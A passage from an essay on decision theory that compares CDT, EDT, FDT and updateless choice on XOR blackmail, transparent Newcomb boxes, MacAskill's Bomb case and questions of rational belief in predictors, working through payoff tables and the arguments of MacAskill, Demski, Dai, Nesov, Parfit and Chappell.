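The letter explains the rule, and the homeowner believes it. If she pays, she can be sure there are no termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure there are termites, and she loses $1,000,000. Under EDT, she therefore pays. The tickle defence doesn't change this, since the figures are the same even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

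But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Suppose that 1% of houses have them. A homeowner disposed to pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and one disposed to refuse has an expected loss of $10,000. Before any letter arrives, EDT also recommends the disposition to refuse, because resolving to refuse is not evidence of termites. An EDT agent would then pay up to $990 to bind itself to refusing. A CDT agent refuses without binding itself.

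XOR blackmail also shows that the argument from success depends on whom we count. Among people who receive the letter, everyone who refuses to pay has termites and no one who pays does, so the payers look much more successful. If we include everyone who might have received it, the refusers do better. In counterfactual mugging, refusing does better if we count only the people who saw heads, but paying does better if we count everyone. An agent choosing its commitments before it learns anything has to count everyone.

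### Updateless choice

An agent that hasn't bound itself can try to get the advantages of binding through updateless choice. It asks which policy looked best before it made its present observations, then does what that policy prescribes for what it now sees. Meacham's cohesive decision theory is a version of this idea. The value of a policy is again its expected utility according to the agent's earlier credences.

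With transparent boxes there are four policies. If the predictor is 99% accurate about what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, their values are:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take both boxes | $990,010 |
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take both boxes | $11,000 |
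| Take both boxes | Take only the large box | $10,010 |

The first policy is best, so an updateless agent leaves the $1,000 if it sees the million and takes the $1,000 if it sees that the large box is empty. A reader of *Coherent Care*, the researcher Abram Demski's essay defending updateless choice, also recommends taking the $1,000 when the large box is empty.

Whether an updateless agent takes the $1,000 when it sees that the large box is empty depends on the predictor's exact rule. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 whether the large box was full or empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate about this, always leaving the $1,000 has an expected value of $990,000, and no other policy is worth more than $11,000. An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even when it sees an empty large box, and gets nothing, which is harder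 to accept than leaving the $1,000 when the large box visibly contains $1 million.

Both rules concern what the agent *would* do if it saw something that it may never see. If a predictor instead forecast what the agent will actually do, and revealed the forecast by filling the box or leaving it empty, it could not be reliable about every agent, because one following the policy in the last row would make either forecast false.

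FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, gives the same answers in these cases. When an FDT agent sees a full box, it considers what would follow from each way its procedure could respond to a full box, and it doesn't treat seeing the box as settling what was predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare responses to one observation at a time but would prefer to compare whole policies. The choice between these methods makes a difference in some problems with several agents.

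An updateless agent can still use what it learns. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects to judging choices by earlier beliefs. He imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus. The earlier beliefs seem to favour avocado, but the person should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that even according to the earlier beliefs, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like.

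The same is true of most ordinary decisions. If an agent's response to seeing rain matters only when it rains, the best policy for rain is whatever an agent that updates its beliefs would do then. Updateless choice differs only when the response to one observation affects what happens if the agent observes something else, as it does when a predictor is involved.

### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what situation it is in and what outcome each act would have should choose the act with the best outcome. Leaving the $1,000, paying the driver in the city and paying after heads all seem to violate this. In MacAskill's own example, Bomb, violating the principle leads to a painful death rather than a loss of money.

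Demski compares applying the principle to criticising a gambler for taking a bet that had excellent odds but lost. A decision problem should include some account of how agents come to be in it, and the choice should be judged by the probabilities in that account.

The comparison is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost can't take the stake back, while an agent looking at two full boxes can still take the $1,000. If a casino let gamblers withdraw their bets after seeing the dice, the losers would do so, and nobody would call that irrational. The casino could admit only people who wouldn't withdraw, and it would then be worth being such a person, but that again shows only which disposition is worth having.

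MacAskill recommends the disposition. He proposes applying CDT separately to acts and to kinds of people, so the hitchhiker should be the kind of person who pays, even though keeping the money is the right act. DiGiovanni also allows that it may be reasonable to convince oneself beforehand that updateless choice is rational. But DiGiovanni thinks it begs the question to tell someone who sees the million that leaving the $1,000 is part of the best policy, because that policy is best only from the standpoint of someone still uncertain about what the boxes contain.

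The agent may not be as certain as it seems, however. To find out what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the predictor might simulate it seeing one. An agent that sees the million might then be the simulation, as in the earlier argument about CDT. If it is, leaving the $1,000 causes the real player to find a million instead of an empty box, which is worth $999,000 to them. If it isn't, leaving the $1,000 costs $1,000. With a credence s that it is the simulation, the agent should leave the $1,000 if

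s × $999,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which holds when s exceeds 0.1%. If both possibilities are equally likely, leaving the $1,000 is ahead by $499,000. An agent that cares about the real player's money can therefore leave the $1,000 while following CDT, and Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply because the agent isn't certain of its situation.

Counterfactual mugging works similarly. If the coin lands tails, the predictor might simulate the agent seeing heads to find out whether it would pay. An agent that sees heads and thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated expects to gain $450 by paying, the same as the policy's expected value before the toss. Here, though, paying is worthwhile only if the agent's credence that it is simulated exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%.

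The simulation argument also explains the difference between the two rules for transparent boxes. Under the original rule, the predictor only needs to model the agent seeing a full box, so an agent that sees an empty one is probably real and can safely take the $1,000. The stricter rule also requires the predictor to model the agent's response to an empty box.

Selfishness is a difficulty for this defence, as it was with closed boxes. Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, observed that an updateless agent values whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Such an agent therefore has to care about its copies, which a selfish agent doesn't. Another reader replied that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves before opening their eyes. Dai agreed, but said the person could answer that they had not in fact done so, and Dai didn't know how to respond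 unless such selfish values could be shown to be wrong. Dai was discussing Bomb, but someone looking at a million dollars could give the same answer.

Many predictors don't simulate anyone. A driver who judges a traveller's honesty from their face does not create a second traveller at a cash machine. The real traveller has overwhelming evidence that the city exists. Under FDT, they should still pay, so the advice rests on the claim that they should evaluate the choice without taking their arrival for granted, not on a belief that they might be simulated. Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs rejects that claim.

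### Learning something or ceasing to care

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents updateless choice as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency, or having desires that conflict over time, as when someone sets an alarm and then keeps pressing snooze. But the sleeper's preferences change merely because morning has come, while the agent in counterfactual mugging has learned how the coin landed, and changing one's mind after learning something isn't usually a fault.

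Depending on what the agent cares about, seeing the coin land may change its values as well as its knowledge. Before the toss, it gives equal weight to the heads and tails outcomes. After the coin lands heads, a selfish agent gives no weight to tails, because it will never experience that outcome. Someone who cared as much about people in merely possible worlds as about people in this one would have no reason to stop counting tails, and could willingly pay the $100. Few people care that much about possible worlds. If the selfish agent refuses because of its values, it isn't making a mistake in reasoning, even though its earlier self would have paid to prevent those values from changing.

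### Whose earlier beliefs count?

A textbook problem specifies the agent's earlier beliefs, such as that the coin is fair and the predictor is 99% accurate, and Demski can say that we should judge a policy by these probabilities. Outside textbooks, an agent has to decide how far back to go. Its beliefs just before the toss may differ from its beliefs before it heard of the predictor, and both may differ from its prior, the credences it held before it had any evidence.

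A bizarre prior can do lasting damage to an updateless agent. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of one in a million that there is a being who pays $1 billion to anyone who *would* burn $100 on learning that no such being exists. Later the agent learns that the being doesn't exist. An agent that updates keeps its $100. But under the prior, a policy of burning the money is worth $1,000 in expected rewards and costs at most $100, so an updateless agent burns it, certain that it will get nothing in return. Stronger evidence wouldn't help, because the being rewards people for ignoring precisely this evidence. The updateless agent avoids this loss only if its prior also included something like an opposite being, which pays people who would keep their money.

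Mathematical facts raise the problem even for an agent with a sensible prior. Suppose the predictor looks at the trillionth digit of π instead of tossing a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if the digit is odd it pays $1,000 to an agent that would have paid. Paying looks like a good policy to someone who hasn't worked out the digit and gives each possibility a credence of a half. An updateless agent sticks to that policy even after working out that the digit is even. But it is unclear why the agent should ignore only the results of hard calculations. If it chose as though it knew no arithmetic, it might pay a predictor that would have rewarded it if 7 + 5 had been 13. Ignoring what it has learned preserves the benefits of such bargains, but an agent needs arithmetic for everything else, and nobody has found a general rule for which facts to ignore. LessWrong's *Open-Minded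 Updatelessness* says that updateless choice works well in well-defined problems but in some senses "does not learn".

A prior can also leave out something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare, meaning drive straight on. Alice's opponent is a predictor that moves first. She gets 0 if it swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor dares if it foresees that Alice would respond by swerving, and swerves if it foresees that she would dare regardless. Alice's best policy is therefore to dare whatever the predictor does, even though she would do better to swerve if she ever saw it dare.

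But some predictors may be "crazy" and dare no matter what Alice would do. If her credence in this is p, always daring is worth −10p and swerving when dared is worth −1, so always daring is better only if p is below 1/10. Suppose this possibility first occurs to Alice when she sees the predictor dare. If she sticks to her policy of always daring, which Macé and colleagues call being closed-minded, she crashes.

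Their alternative is open-minded updatelessness. When an agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of this at the outset, then follows whichever still-available policy is best by that prior. If Alice decides that she should have given crazy and ordinary predictors equal credence, always daring is worth −5 and swerving when dared is worth −1, so she swerves. Seeing the predictor dare brought the possibility to mind, but her new credence of a half is a correction to her prior, not simply an update on what she saw.

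An ordinary predictor that foresees how Alice will react can exploit this by choosing to dare so that she thinks of crazy predictors. She then gets −1, when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best according to its corrected prior and be safe from such manipulation. They prefer following the best policy, partly because they worry that AI systems might rush into catastrophic commitments to get ahead of rivals.

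The agent that burns $100 considered the strange being and gave it too much credence, so open-mindedness, which repairs omissions, doesn't help. To stop the agent from burning the money, we would have to let it replace old credences that it now considers unreasonable. The more freely it may do this, the more its choice depends on its present judgement and the less protection it has against predictors that exploit changes of mind. Someone who binds themselves because of a bizarre belief is also stuck with the result, but they can limit the binding to a single case, whereas updateless choice applies an old prior to everything the agent does.

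The table below compares the advice for an agent that is sure it isn't a simulation. The predictor models the agent's reasoning, and updateless choice uses the probabilities given in each story. The last column shows what the agent would have committed to before the prediction or toss, if it had known about the problem and been able to bind itself.

| What the agent knows | CDT | EDT | FDT | Updateless choice | Binding beforehand |
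|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: contents of the closed box unknown | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box | One box |
| Transparent boxes: the million is there | Both boxes | Both boxes | Large box only | Large box only | Large box only |
| Parfit's hitchhiker: already in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging: the coin landed heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay |
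| XOR blackmail: the letter has arrived | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

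## What if the evidence contradicts the belief about the predictor?

An agent that would leave $1,000 beside a visible million can expect to see the million, so seeing it fits the belief that the predictor is reliable. But in Bomb, MacAskill's case against FDT, an agent that follows FDT sees something it should almost never see if its belief about the predictor is true.

### A bomb in the left box

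*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to forecast its choice. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she explained that she had predicted Right and so planted the bomb. The agent has a happy life, but it is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect and nobody to deter.

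CDT and EDT both favour paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT favours taking Left, the box with the bomb. If the agent's procedure selected Left, it would also have selected Left in the simulation, so the predictor would not have put a bomb there and the agent would have kept its $100.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality. FDT's answer in Bomb depends on both, because the notion of causality connects the agent's choice to the simulation and updatelessness keeps the agent from treating the bomb as a settled fact.

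Let D be the dollar value the agent puts on its own life. A disposition to take Left has an expected cost of D × 10⁻²⁴, and a disposition to take Right costs $100. Left is the better disposition unless D exceeds $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

### What did the simulated agent see?

MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb, and Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the essay that FDT's advice depends on this. Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty left box. It would take Left, and the predictor would leave the real box empty too. A real agent would then see a bomb only if the predictor had made its one error in a trillion trillion. The prediction didn't depend on how the agent responds to a bomb, so even updateless choice favours paying the $100. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asked why an FDT agent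 wouldn't simply take Left unless it sees a bomb there, which is what it should do with this predictor.

If the simulated agent did see a bomb, the reader's rule fails, because the simulated agent would take Right, the predictor would plant the bomb, and the real agent would have to pay. Schmied rewrote the story as "Bomb*" to make this explicit. The predictor now forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in the left box, and plants one only if the forecast is Right. The new version has no note and doesn't mention a simulation. The penalty for taking the right box is hours of cleaning up after a glitter bomb instead of a $100 fee.

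Schmied was right to remove the note. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) observes that the predictor can't write an informative note until she knows the result of the simulation, so she can't show the simulated agent the same note. She would have to work out what the agent would do if it read the note, and then leave the note and the bomb only for an agent that would take Right.

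A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also pointed out that if a truthful note or a transparent box reveals what the agent will actually do, the agent can do the opposite, so the predictor can't be reliable about every agent. Bomb* avoids this problem because the predictor forecasts only how the agent would respond to a bomb, and an agent that would take Left almost never sees one. The arguments below are easiest to assess using Schmied's rule for the predictor and MacAskill's $100 fee.

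### Nothing left to be uncertain about

MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb and knows what will happen if it takes either box. Taking Left therefore violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent certain of the outcomes should choose the best one. He anticipates the reply that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. He answers first that an agent has a credence of 1 in whatever counts as its evidence, and second that a similar principle would cover agents that are almost certain. The second answer is hard to reject, because an agent only 99.9% sure that the bomb will kill it should still pay $100 if it values its life at $101.

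*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* agrees and adds that it doesn't matter how rare the situation is. The agent is in it, and burning to death won't bring any benefit.

The essay also has a case that doesn't rely on a rare error. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates each person to find out whether, thirty years after waking, they would painfully cut off their own leg for no benefit. She wakes only the people she expects to do it. Thirty years later, someone who woke up must decide whether to do it. FDT favours cutting off the leg, and the essay calls this crazy because the person is already awake.

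This person's evidence fits their belief about the predictor, since people who would cut off a leg can expect to be woken. The case is Parfit's hitchhiker with a much greater sacrifice, and a defender of FDT can reply that losing a leg is worth it for decades of life. The agent in Bomb can't give a similar reply, because its disposition was supposed to save it $100 and instead it is about to die. So someone who accepts paying the driver, or even losing the leg, may still want a separate argument for taking the bomb.

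### A scene that should almost never happen

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) argues that Left is the correct choice because an agent disposed to take Left finds the left box empty and keeps its $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. The post quotes Vaniver, a LessWrong contributor, who compares judging FDT by the one case with a bomb to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed.

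The comparison with a plane passenger, like Demski's with a gambler, omits the fact that the agent can still back out. A passenger who learned at the gate that the plane would crash would go home, and the agent in Bomb can still pay the $100.

Soares makes a more ambitious argument in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He begins with an agent that can take either $1 or $100. The agent is told that it will take the $100 only if a cosmic ray has struck its brain, in which case it will also need a $1,000 hospital visit. An EDT agent takes the $1, because taking the $100 would be evidence of the cosmic ray. A CDT agent takes the $100 anyway, so what it was told about itself turns out to be false. Soares concludes that a good decision theory can make some bad situations impossible for the agents that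 follow it.

He thinks FDT does this with predictors. To forecast an agent's choice, a predictor has to imagine the agent in situations that may never arise, and how the agent would act in them helps determine which ones do. If the predictor in Bomb were infallible, an agent that would take Left could face a bomb only in the predictor's imagination. Its willingness to burn would save it $100, and it would never actually burn.

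That is a good argument about an infallible predictor, but MacAskill's predictor can make mistakes. Her low error rate makes the scene extremely unlikely, but still possible, for an agent that would take Left. If the scene is real, the agent can take Left without contradiction, and the bomb will go off.

### Might the bomb be simulated?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion* denies that an FDT agent takes Left knowing for certain that it will burn. As with the transparent boxes, the agent might be the simulation, in which case taking Left leads to an empty box and saves $100.

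Dai accepts that the agent might be unsure whether it is real, but a selfish agent has no reason to save the real person $100, and choosing Left will kill it if it is real. People plausibly have such selfish values, so Dai thinks a version of MacAskill's objection works for humans. Dai sees less of a problem for AI systems, because there seems to be no good reason to build them with these values.

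An agent that cares about the real person as much as about itself doesn't get a clear answer from the simulation argument either. Suppose it follows CDT, values a life at $10 million, and knows that the simulated agent always sees a bomb. If it is disposed to take Right, it will see a bomb both in the simulation and in reality, so it should consider itself equally likely to be simulated or real. Taking Left would then have an even chance of saving $100 and an even chance of losing a life, so Right is better. But if it is disposed to take Left, it will see a bomb in every simulation and in only one real case in a trillion trillion. Seeing a bomb is then overwhelming evidence that the agent is simulated, so Left is better.

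Each disposition leads to beliefs that support it. An agent already disposed to take Left can therefore justify doing so, but an agent disposed to take Right has no reason to change.

As in Parfit's hitchhiker, FDT's advice doesn't depend on the predictor simulating the agent. A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion* proposed a predictor that analyses the agent's brain instead. FDT would still seem to favour Left, but the agent would have little reason to doubt that it is real and about to burn.

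### Are the two sides reading the same problem?

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, thinks Bomb is a misleading example for anyone unfamiliar with updateless choice. Most readers assume the scene is really happening, while someone used to updateless choice takes the story to be about how the agent would respond to seeing a bomb, whether or not it ever sees one. In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Nesov says that if the agent would take Left, the scene is almost entirely "a figment of predictor's imagination".

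Another reader, who thought that anything that happens to someone is real by definition, asked what the thought experiment could be about if its events weren't supposed to be real. Nesov replied that we can ask how someone would react if the sky turned green. The person in the question sees a green sky, but it doesn't follow that the sky is green.

Nesov's diagnosis explains why the two sides often talk past each other. Defenders bring up the other trillion trillion cases, which seem irrelevant to critics picturing one person and one bomb. But the diagnosis doesn't remove the disagreement. Even if MacAskill stipulated that the scene is real and that the predictor has made her one mistake, updateless choice would still favour Left, because the policy of taking Left already allowed for that mistake. MacAskill would still pay the $100.

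*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay only brings expense and police attention, so the extortionist predicts how each company would respond and attacks only those that would pay. He almost never attacks a company with a firm policy of refusing. Once in a trillion trillion times, he predicts wrongly and such a company loses its data. The post describes critics as judging this one outcome and defenders as judging the policy, and doubts that the word "rational" settles which they should judge.

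The comparison makes refusing to pay in Bomb look more sensible than it is. A real company that refuses to pay an extortionist may discourage the next one, so it has a reason to refuse even after an attack. The agent in Bomb has no such reason, because they are the last person in the universe and there is no one left to discourage.

The post also argues that weighing a lethal explosion against $100 tempts people to play safe out of fear. We can check how much MacAskill's objection depends on this by replacing the bomb with a $200 fine. Taking Left after seeing the fine would cost only $100 more than taking Right. It would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs, but far fewer people would call it insane. MacAskill's principle therefore still applies without the bomb, but much of its persuasive force probably comes from the horror of the original story.

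### How much doubt would change the answer?

In the story, the agent believes that the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Schmied notes that someone who met such an unlikely situation in real life should rethink all their assumptions and wonder whether they had gone crazy. The agent in Bomb* doesn't, because the hypothetical problem stipulates the agent's beliefs. The arguments so far have taken that belief as given, but we can also ask what a person could still believe with a bomb in front of them.

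None of these writers works out the effect of a small doubt, but the calculation is short. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of one in a million that the claim about the predictor's accuracy is false. If it is false, a bomb is in the left box half the time, whatever the agent would do. The agent is disposed to take Left, and it sees a bomb. Before looking, its credences in the two ways this could happen were:

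The claim is false and there is a bomb: 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The claim is true and there is a bomb: about 1 × 10⁻²⁴ = 10⁻²⁴

The agent was almost certain that the predictor was reliable, but after a single glance it should favour "the claim is false" by about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

An agent disposed to take Right would become slightly more confident in the predictor after seeing the same bomb. A reliable predictor would nearly always have planted a bomb for such an agent, while an unreliable one would have done so only half the time. The evidence contradicts the belief only for an agent that would take Left.

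CDT and EDT favour Right with or without the doubt, since the bomb is visible either way. The doubt matters for an agent choosing its policy beforehand. A policy of taking Left now carries a risk of death of about 5 in 10 million and saves about $100. It is the better policy only if

D × 5 × 10⁻⁷ < $100

so the agent must value its life below about $200 million. Without the doubt, the limit was $10²⁶. The table shows how quickly the limit falls as the doubt grows.

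| Credence that the accuracy claim is false | Odds that it is false, once an agent disposed to take Left sees a bomb | Left is the better policy if the agent values its life below |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zero | $10²⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | $200 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | 10¹⁹ to 1 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 | $200,000 |

A doubt of one in a million about the predictor wouldn't lead everyone to prefer a policy of taking Right. With that doubt, a policy of taking Left adds about as much risk of death as a forty-mile drive on American roads, which many people would accept to save $100. Someone who values their life at $10 million, close to the figure that American regulators use, would still choose the policy of taking Left. That policy would require them to take Left even after seeing a bomb there, when they would be almost certain that the predictor was a fraud.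 They would prefer a policy of taking Right only if their doubt exceeded 1 in 50,000.

A realistic doubt would be much larger than that. If someone had tested the predictor once a second since the Big Bang, they would have completed less than a millionth of a trillion trillion trials. Even a perfect record might be a forgery or a false memory, and a genuine one might still not be evidence of predictive ability. A predictor who plants a bomb every time, and has only met people who then paid the $100 to avoid it, has never made a mistake, but she can't predict anything about an agent that would take Left. If the agent's doubt is about a predictor like this one, a bomb is certain if the claim about the predictor is false, and the dollar limits in the lower three rows of the table are halved.

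With a doubt of 1 in 1,000, almost anyone setting a policy beforehand would choose to take Right on seeing a bomb. An agent that acts on what it believes at the moment of choice also takes Right, so the two approaches agree. A reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion* argues that FDT also favours Right in nearly every version of the story once the agent allows for some uncertainty about the predictor and her notes, because even a little makes the left box too dangerous.

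This requires the agent to have had the doubt before it saw the bomb. An updateless agent that first thinks of fraud when it looks into the box will still take Left if it sticks to its original prior. The open-minded updateless agent that Macé and colleagues propose would work out how much credence it should have given fraud from the start, and if it settled on 1 in 1,000, it would pay the $100.

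None of this affects the case as MacAskill wrote it. If the story stipulates that the agent can't doubt the predictor's accuracy, a policy of taking Left is better for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶, but there is still a bomb in the box. MacAskill would pay the $100, a committed defender of FDT would take Left, and further evidence about the predictor couldn't change either of their minds.

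## Is it rational to act on a belief in a predictor that is false or unfounded?

The person in MacAskill's bomb case can't doubt the predictor, because the story stipulates what they believe. Real people come to believe in predictors for many reasons, and some of those predictors don't exist. Someone who takes one box because of a dream may be as confident as someone who has watched a thousand correct predictions. Whether both choose rationally depends on whether we judge a choice by the person's beliefs, their evidence, or the facts.

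### Belief, evidence and fact

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) holds that reasons come from the facts, while rationality depends on a person's beliefs. If he falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. If a dangerous treatment would save someone's life but they don't know that it would, they have most reason to take it, yet taking it would be irrational.

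A false belief can still be well supported, so Parfit's later book *On What Matters* adds a standard based on evidence. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that to apply this standard we suppose that the agent believes what the evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and that those beliefs are true. The act is wrong by this standard if it would be wrong under those suppositions. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, show why we need this standard with two versions of a case from Bernard Williams. In both, someone who wants a gin and tonic believes that a glass of petrol contains one. In one version, a barman has served the drink, and it looks and smells right. In the other, the glass is in a mechanic's garage and smells of petrol. The belief is false in both versions, but only the person in the garage is ignoring the evidence.

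Beliefs about predictors can go wrong in the same ways. Recall the person fooled by bribed witnesses and the person convinced by a dream, each with a credence of 0.99 that the forecast matches their choice. If the closed box is empty whenever there is no predictor, EDT gives these answers:

| Case | Judged by the agent's beliefs | Judged by its evidence | Judged by the truth about the predictor |
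|---|---|---|---|
| Bribed witnesses, no predictor | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| A dream, real predictor | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| A dream, no predictor | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The only fact the last column leaves out is what the closed box holds. If we count it, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in every row, as the imaginary friend who can see inside would confirm. EDT's case for taking one box therefore depends on a standard that ignores some of the facts.

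The Philosophers' Magazine considers replacing Parfit's several senses of "wrong" with a single sense applied to different bodies of information. We would then ask what someone ought to do "given only" certain information. The article finds this phrase hard to make sense of. For example, we can't say what someone ought to do given only that they made a promise, because it matters whether they made it freely. Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty. Nobody can say what the agent should do given only that a predictor is 99% accurate, since EDT's answer changes if the closed box is transparent and FDT's changes if the predictor merely tests for a gene.

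### Coherent but unreasonable

EDT and CDT both calculate with the agent's own credences, so any criticism of foolish credences has to come from outside those theories. Decision theorists can accept this without calling the dreamer rational. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he thinks rationality involves more than maximising expected utility, including responding adequately to evidence.

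Fogal and Worsnip think there are two kinds of rationality, neither of which reduces to the other. Structural rationality concerns whether someone's attitudes fit together, and substantive rationality concerns whether those attitudes are reasonable. Their example is Tom, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but that he himself can't fly, having tried several times. His belief that he is Superman is unreasonable, and his three beliefs are inconsistent. Tom's brother Tim believes that he himself is Superman and can fly. Tim's beliefs fit together better than Tom's, but more of them go against the evidence.

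An evidential decision theorist who takes one box because of a dream resembles Tim, since the choice fits an unreasonable belief. Someone who believed the dream and accepted EDT but still took both boxes would resemble Tom. If there is no predictor, the two-boxer gets $1,000 and the one-boxer gets nothing, because the two-boxer's failure to act on the belief offsets the mistake of holding it.

We could instead calculate EDT's values with the probabilities that the evidence supports, whatever the agent believes. The dreamer should then take both boxes. This is sound advice from an onlooker, but the dreamer can't follow it for the right reason while still believing the dream, because it would seem like advice to give up a million dollars.

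### Does the choice inherit the fault?

Parfit discusses a man who wants to smoke because he irrationally believes that smoking is good for his health. According to Parfit, the man's desire isn't irrational, since the belief would give him a good reason to smoke if it were true. Chappell, in *Inherited irrationality* (2009), argues that the irrational belief makes both the desire and the act irrational. If someone irrationally believes two premises and validly draws a conclusion from them, the conclusion is unwarranted too, and Chappell sees no reason to treat acts differently.

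Chappell's main argument relies on the principle that if someone rationally ought to believe an act is irrational for them, then it is irrational for them. The smoker ought to believe that he has no reason to smoke, so smoking is irrational for him even though he doesn't realise it. A defender of Parfit could restrict the principle to people who actually have the belief they ought to have. Chappell replies that acting consistently with a foolish belief isn't necessarily sensible.

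Parfit does say that the man is being irrational *when* he wants to smoke, but places the irrationality in the belief. Chappell finds this too weak. If the man forms the desire over dinner, he is also being irrational when he eats, but nobody would criticise him for eating, because eating, unlike smoking, has nothing to do with his belief. Chappell adds that if smoking turned out to be healthy, the smoker would have been lucky, but we could still criticise him for ignoring his evidence.

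By Chappell's principle, taking one box because of a dream is irrational, even if the predictor turns out to be real. Someone fooled by bribed witnesses chooses rationally if EDT is correct. These verdicts seem closer to how we ordinarily judge people, since we sympathise more with the victim of an elaborate fraud than with someone who gives up $1,000 because of a dream. Parfit's view has the advantage of showing that the dreamer's mistake is in the belief, not in the decision theory.

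An unreasonable belief doesn't always lead to a different choice. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 in the predictor's accuracy, but the evidence supports only 0.6. Even at 0.6, EDT values taking one box at $600,000 and taking both at $401,000, so a reasonable person following EDT would take one box too.

### Could anyone reasonably believe the story?

Some philosophers think that no evidence could support belief in Newcomb's predictor. J. L. Mackie argued in "Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation" (1977) that the situation, on its intended interpretation, cannot occur. Anyone who agrees can advise a believer to drop the belief and take both boxes. One argument for this advice is that if the link between forecast and choice works regardless of how the agent deliberates, the agent has nothing to decide. If deliberation does make a difference, the agent can't know before deciding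 that the forecast will match.

This leaves out predictors that forecast the deliberation itself. People can often foresee which job a close friend will accept by thinking through the reasons the friend will find convincing, and the friend still has to decide. The agent also doesn't have to know that the forecast will match their choice. A credence slightly above one half is enough for EDT to recommend one box, and a long record of correct predictions could support that credence. Rejecting the official story doesn't always favour taking both boxes, either. If the host secretly fills the closed box after seeing the agent take it alone, the story is false, but even CDT favours taking one box.

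José Luis Bermúdez argues in a 2018 essay that the conflict between EDT and CDT cannot arise for an agent able to recognise it. To recognise it, she has to know her own credences and values, and that she maximises expected utility. Bermúdez thinks the tickle defence then succeeds, because her act gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. That is plausible if she has already settled how to decide. But an agent still wavering between EDT and CDT can know her values and all her credences about the boxes without knowing what she will do. A good predictor may have foreseen which theory she would follow, so her choice could still give her evidence about what is in the box.

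Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, denies that there is a right choice. He draws on Richard Jeffrey, a founder of modern EDT, who in his last book (2004) no longer regarded Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem. Jeffrey likened it to Escher's staircase, on which people keep climbing and end up where they started. Slezak tries to explain the illusion. He thinks the agent is playing against itself, with the predictor as a kind of mirror, because the problem has the same structure as a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. To find its best move, the agent has to consider the predictor's forecast, which depends on the move it is trying to find.

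Slezak accuses other philosophers of retelling the story to make it causally plausible. If the predictor reads an earlier brain state, for example, a reliable one would also have anticipated any later change of mind. He concludes that the relevant brain state is the one at the moment of decision, which an earlier forecast could have used only through backward causation.

But Slezak's predictor is right only 95% of the time, and a forecast can be that good without using the decision, just as a weather forecast doesn't use tomorrow's rain. Despite the circularity, an agent can still compare the case in which it takes one box and the predictor probably foresaw this with the case in which it takes both and the predictor probably foresaw that. The two camps disagree about whether this comparison should guide the choice.

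Arif Ahmed called the original story science fiction but thinks it illustrates a real conflict. In his introduction to a 2018 collection of essays on the problem, he treats the problem as a conflict between causal and evidential reasoning, which on this reading can arise without a predictor. One of his examples is voting in a large election, where one vote almost certainly changes nothing but may be evidence of how similar people will vote. Bermúdez doubts that voters generally think this way. Whether they do is a factual question, and like-minded voters are much easier to believe in than a near-perfect predictor.

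### Two games in one story

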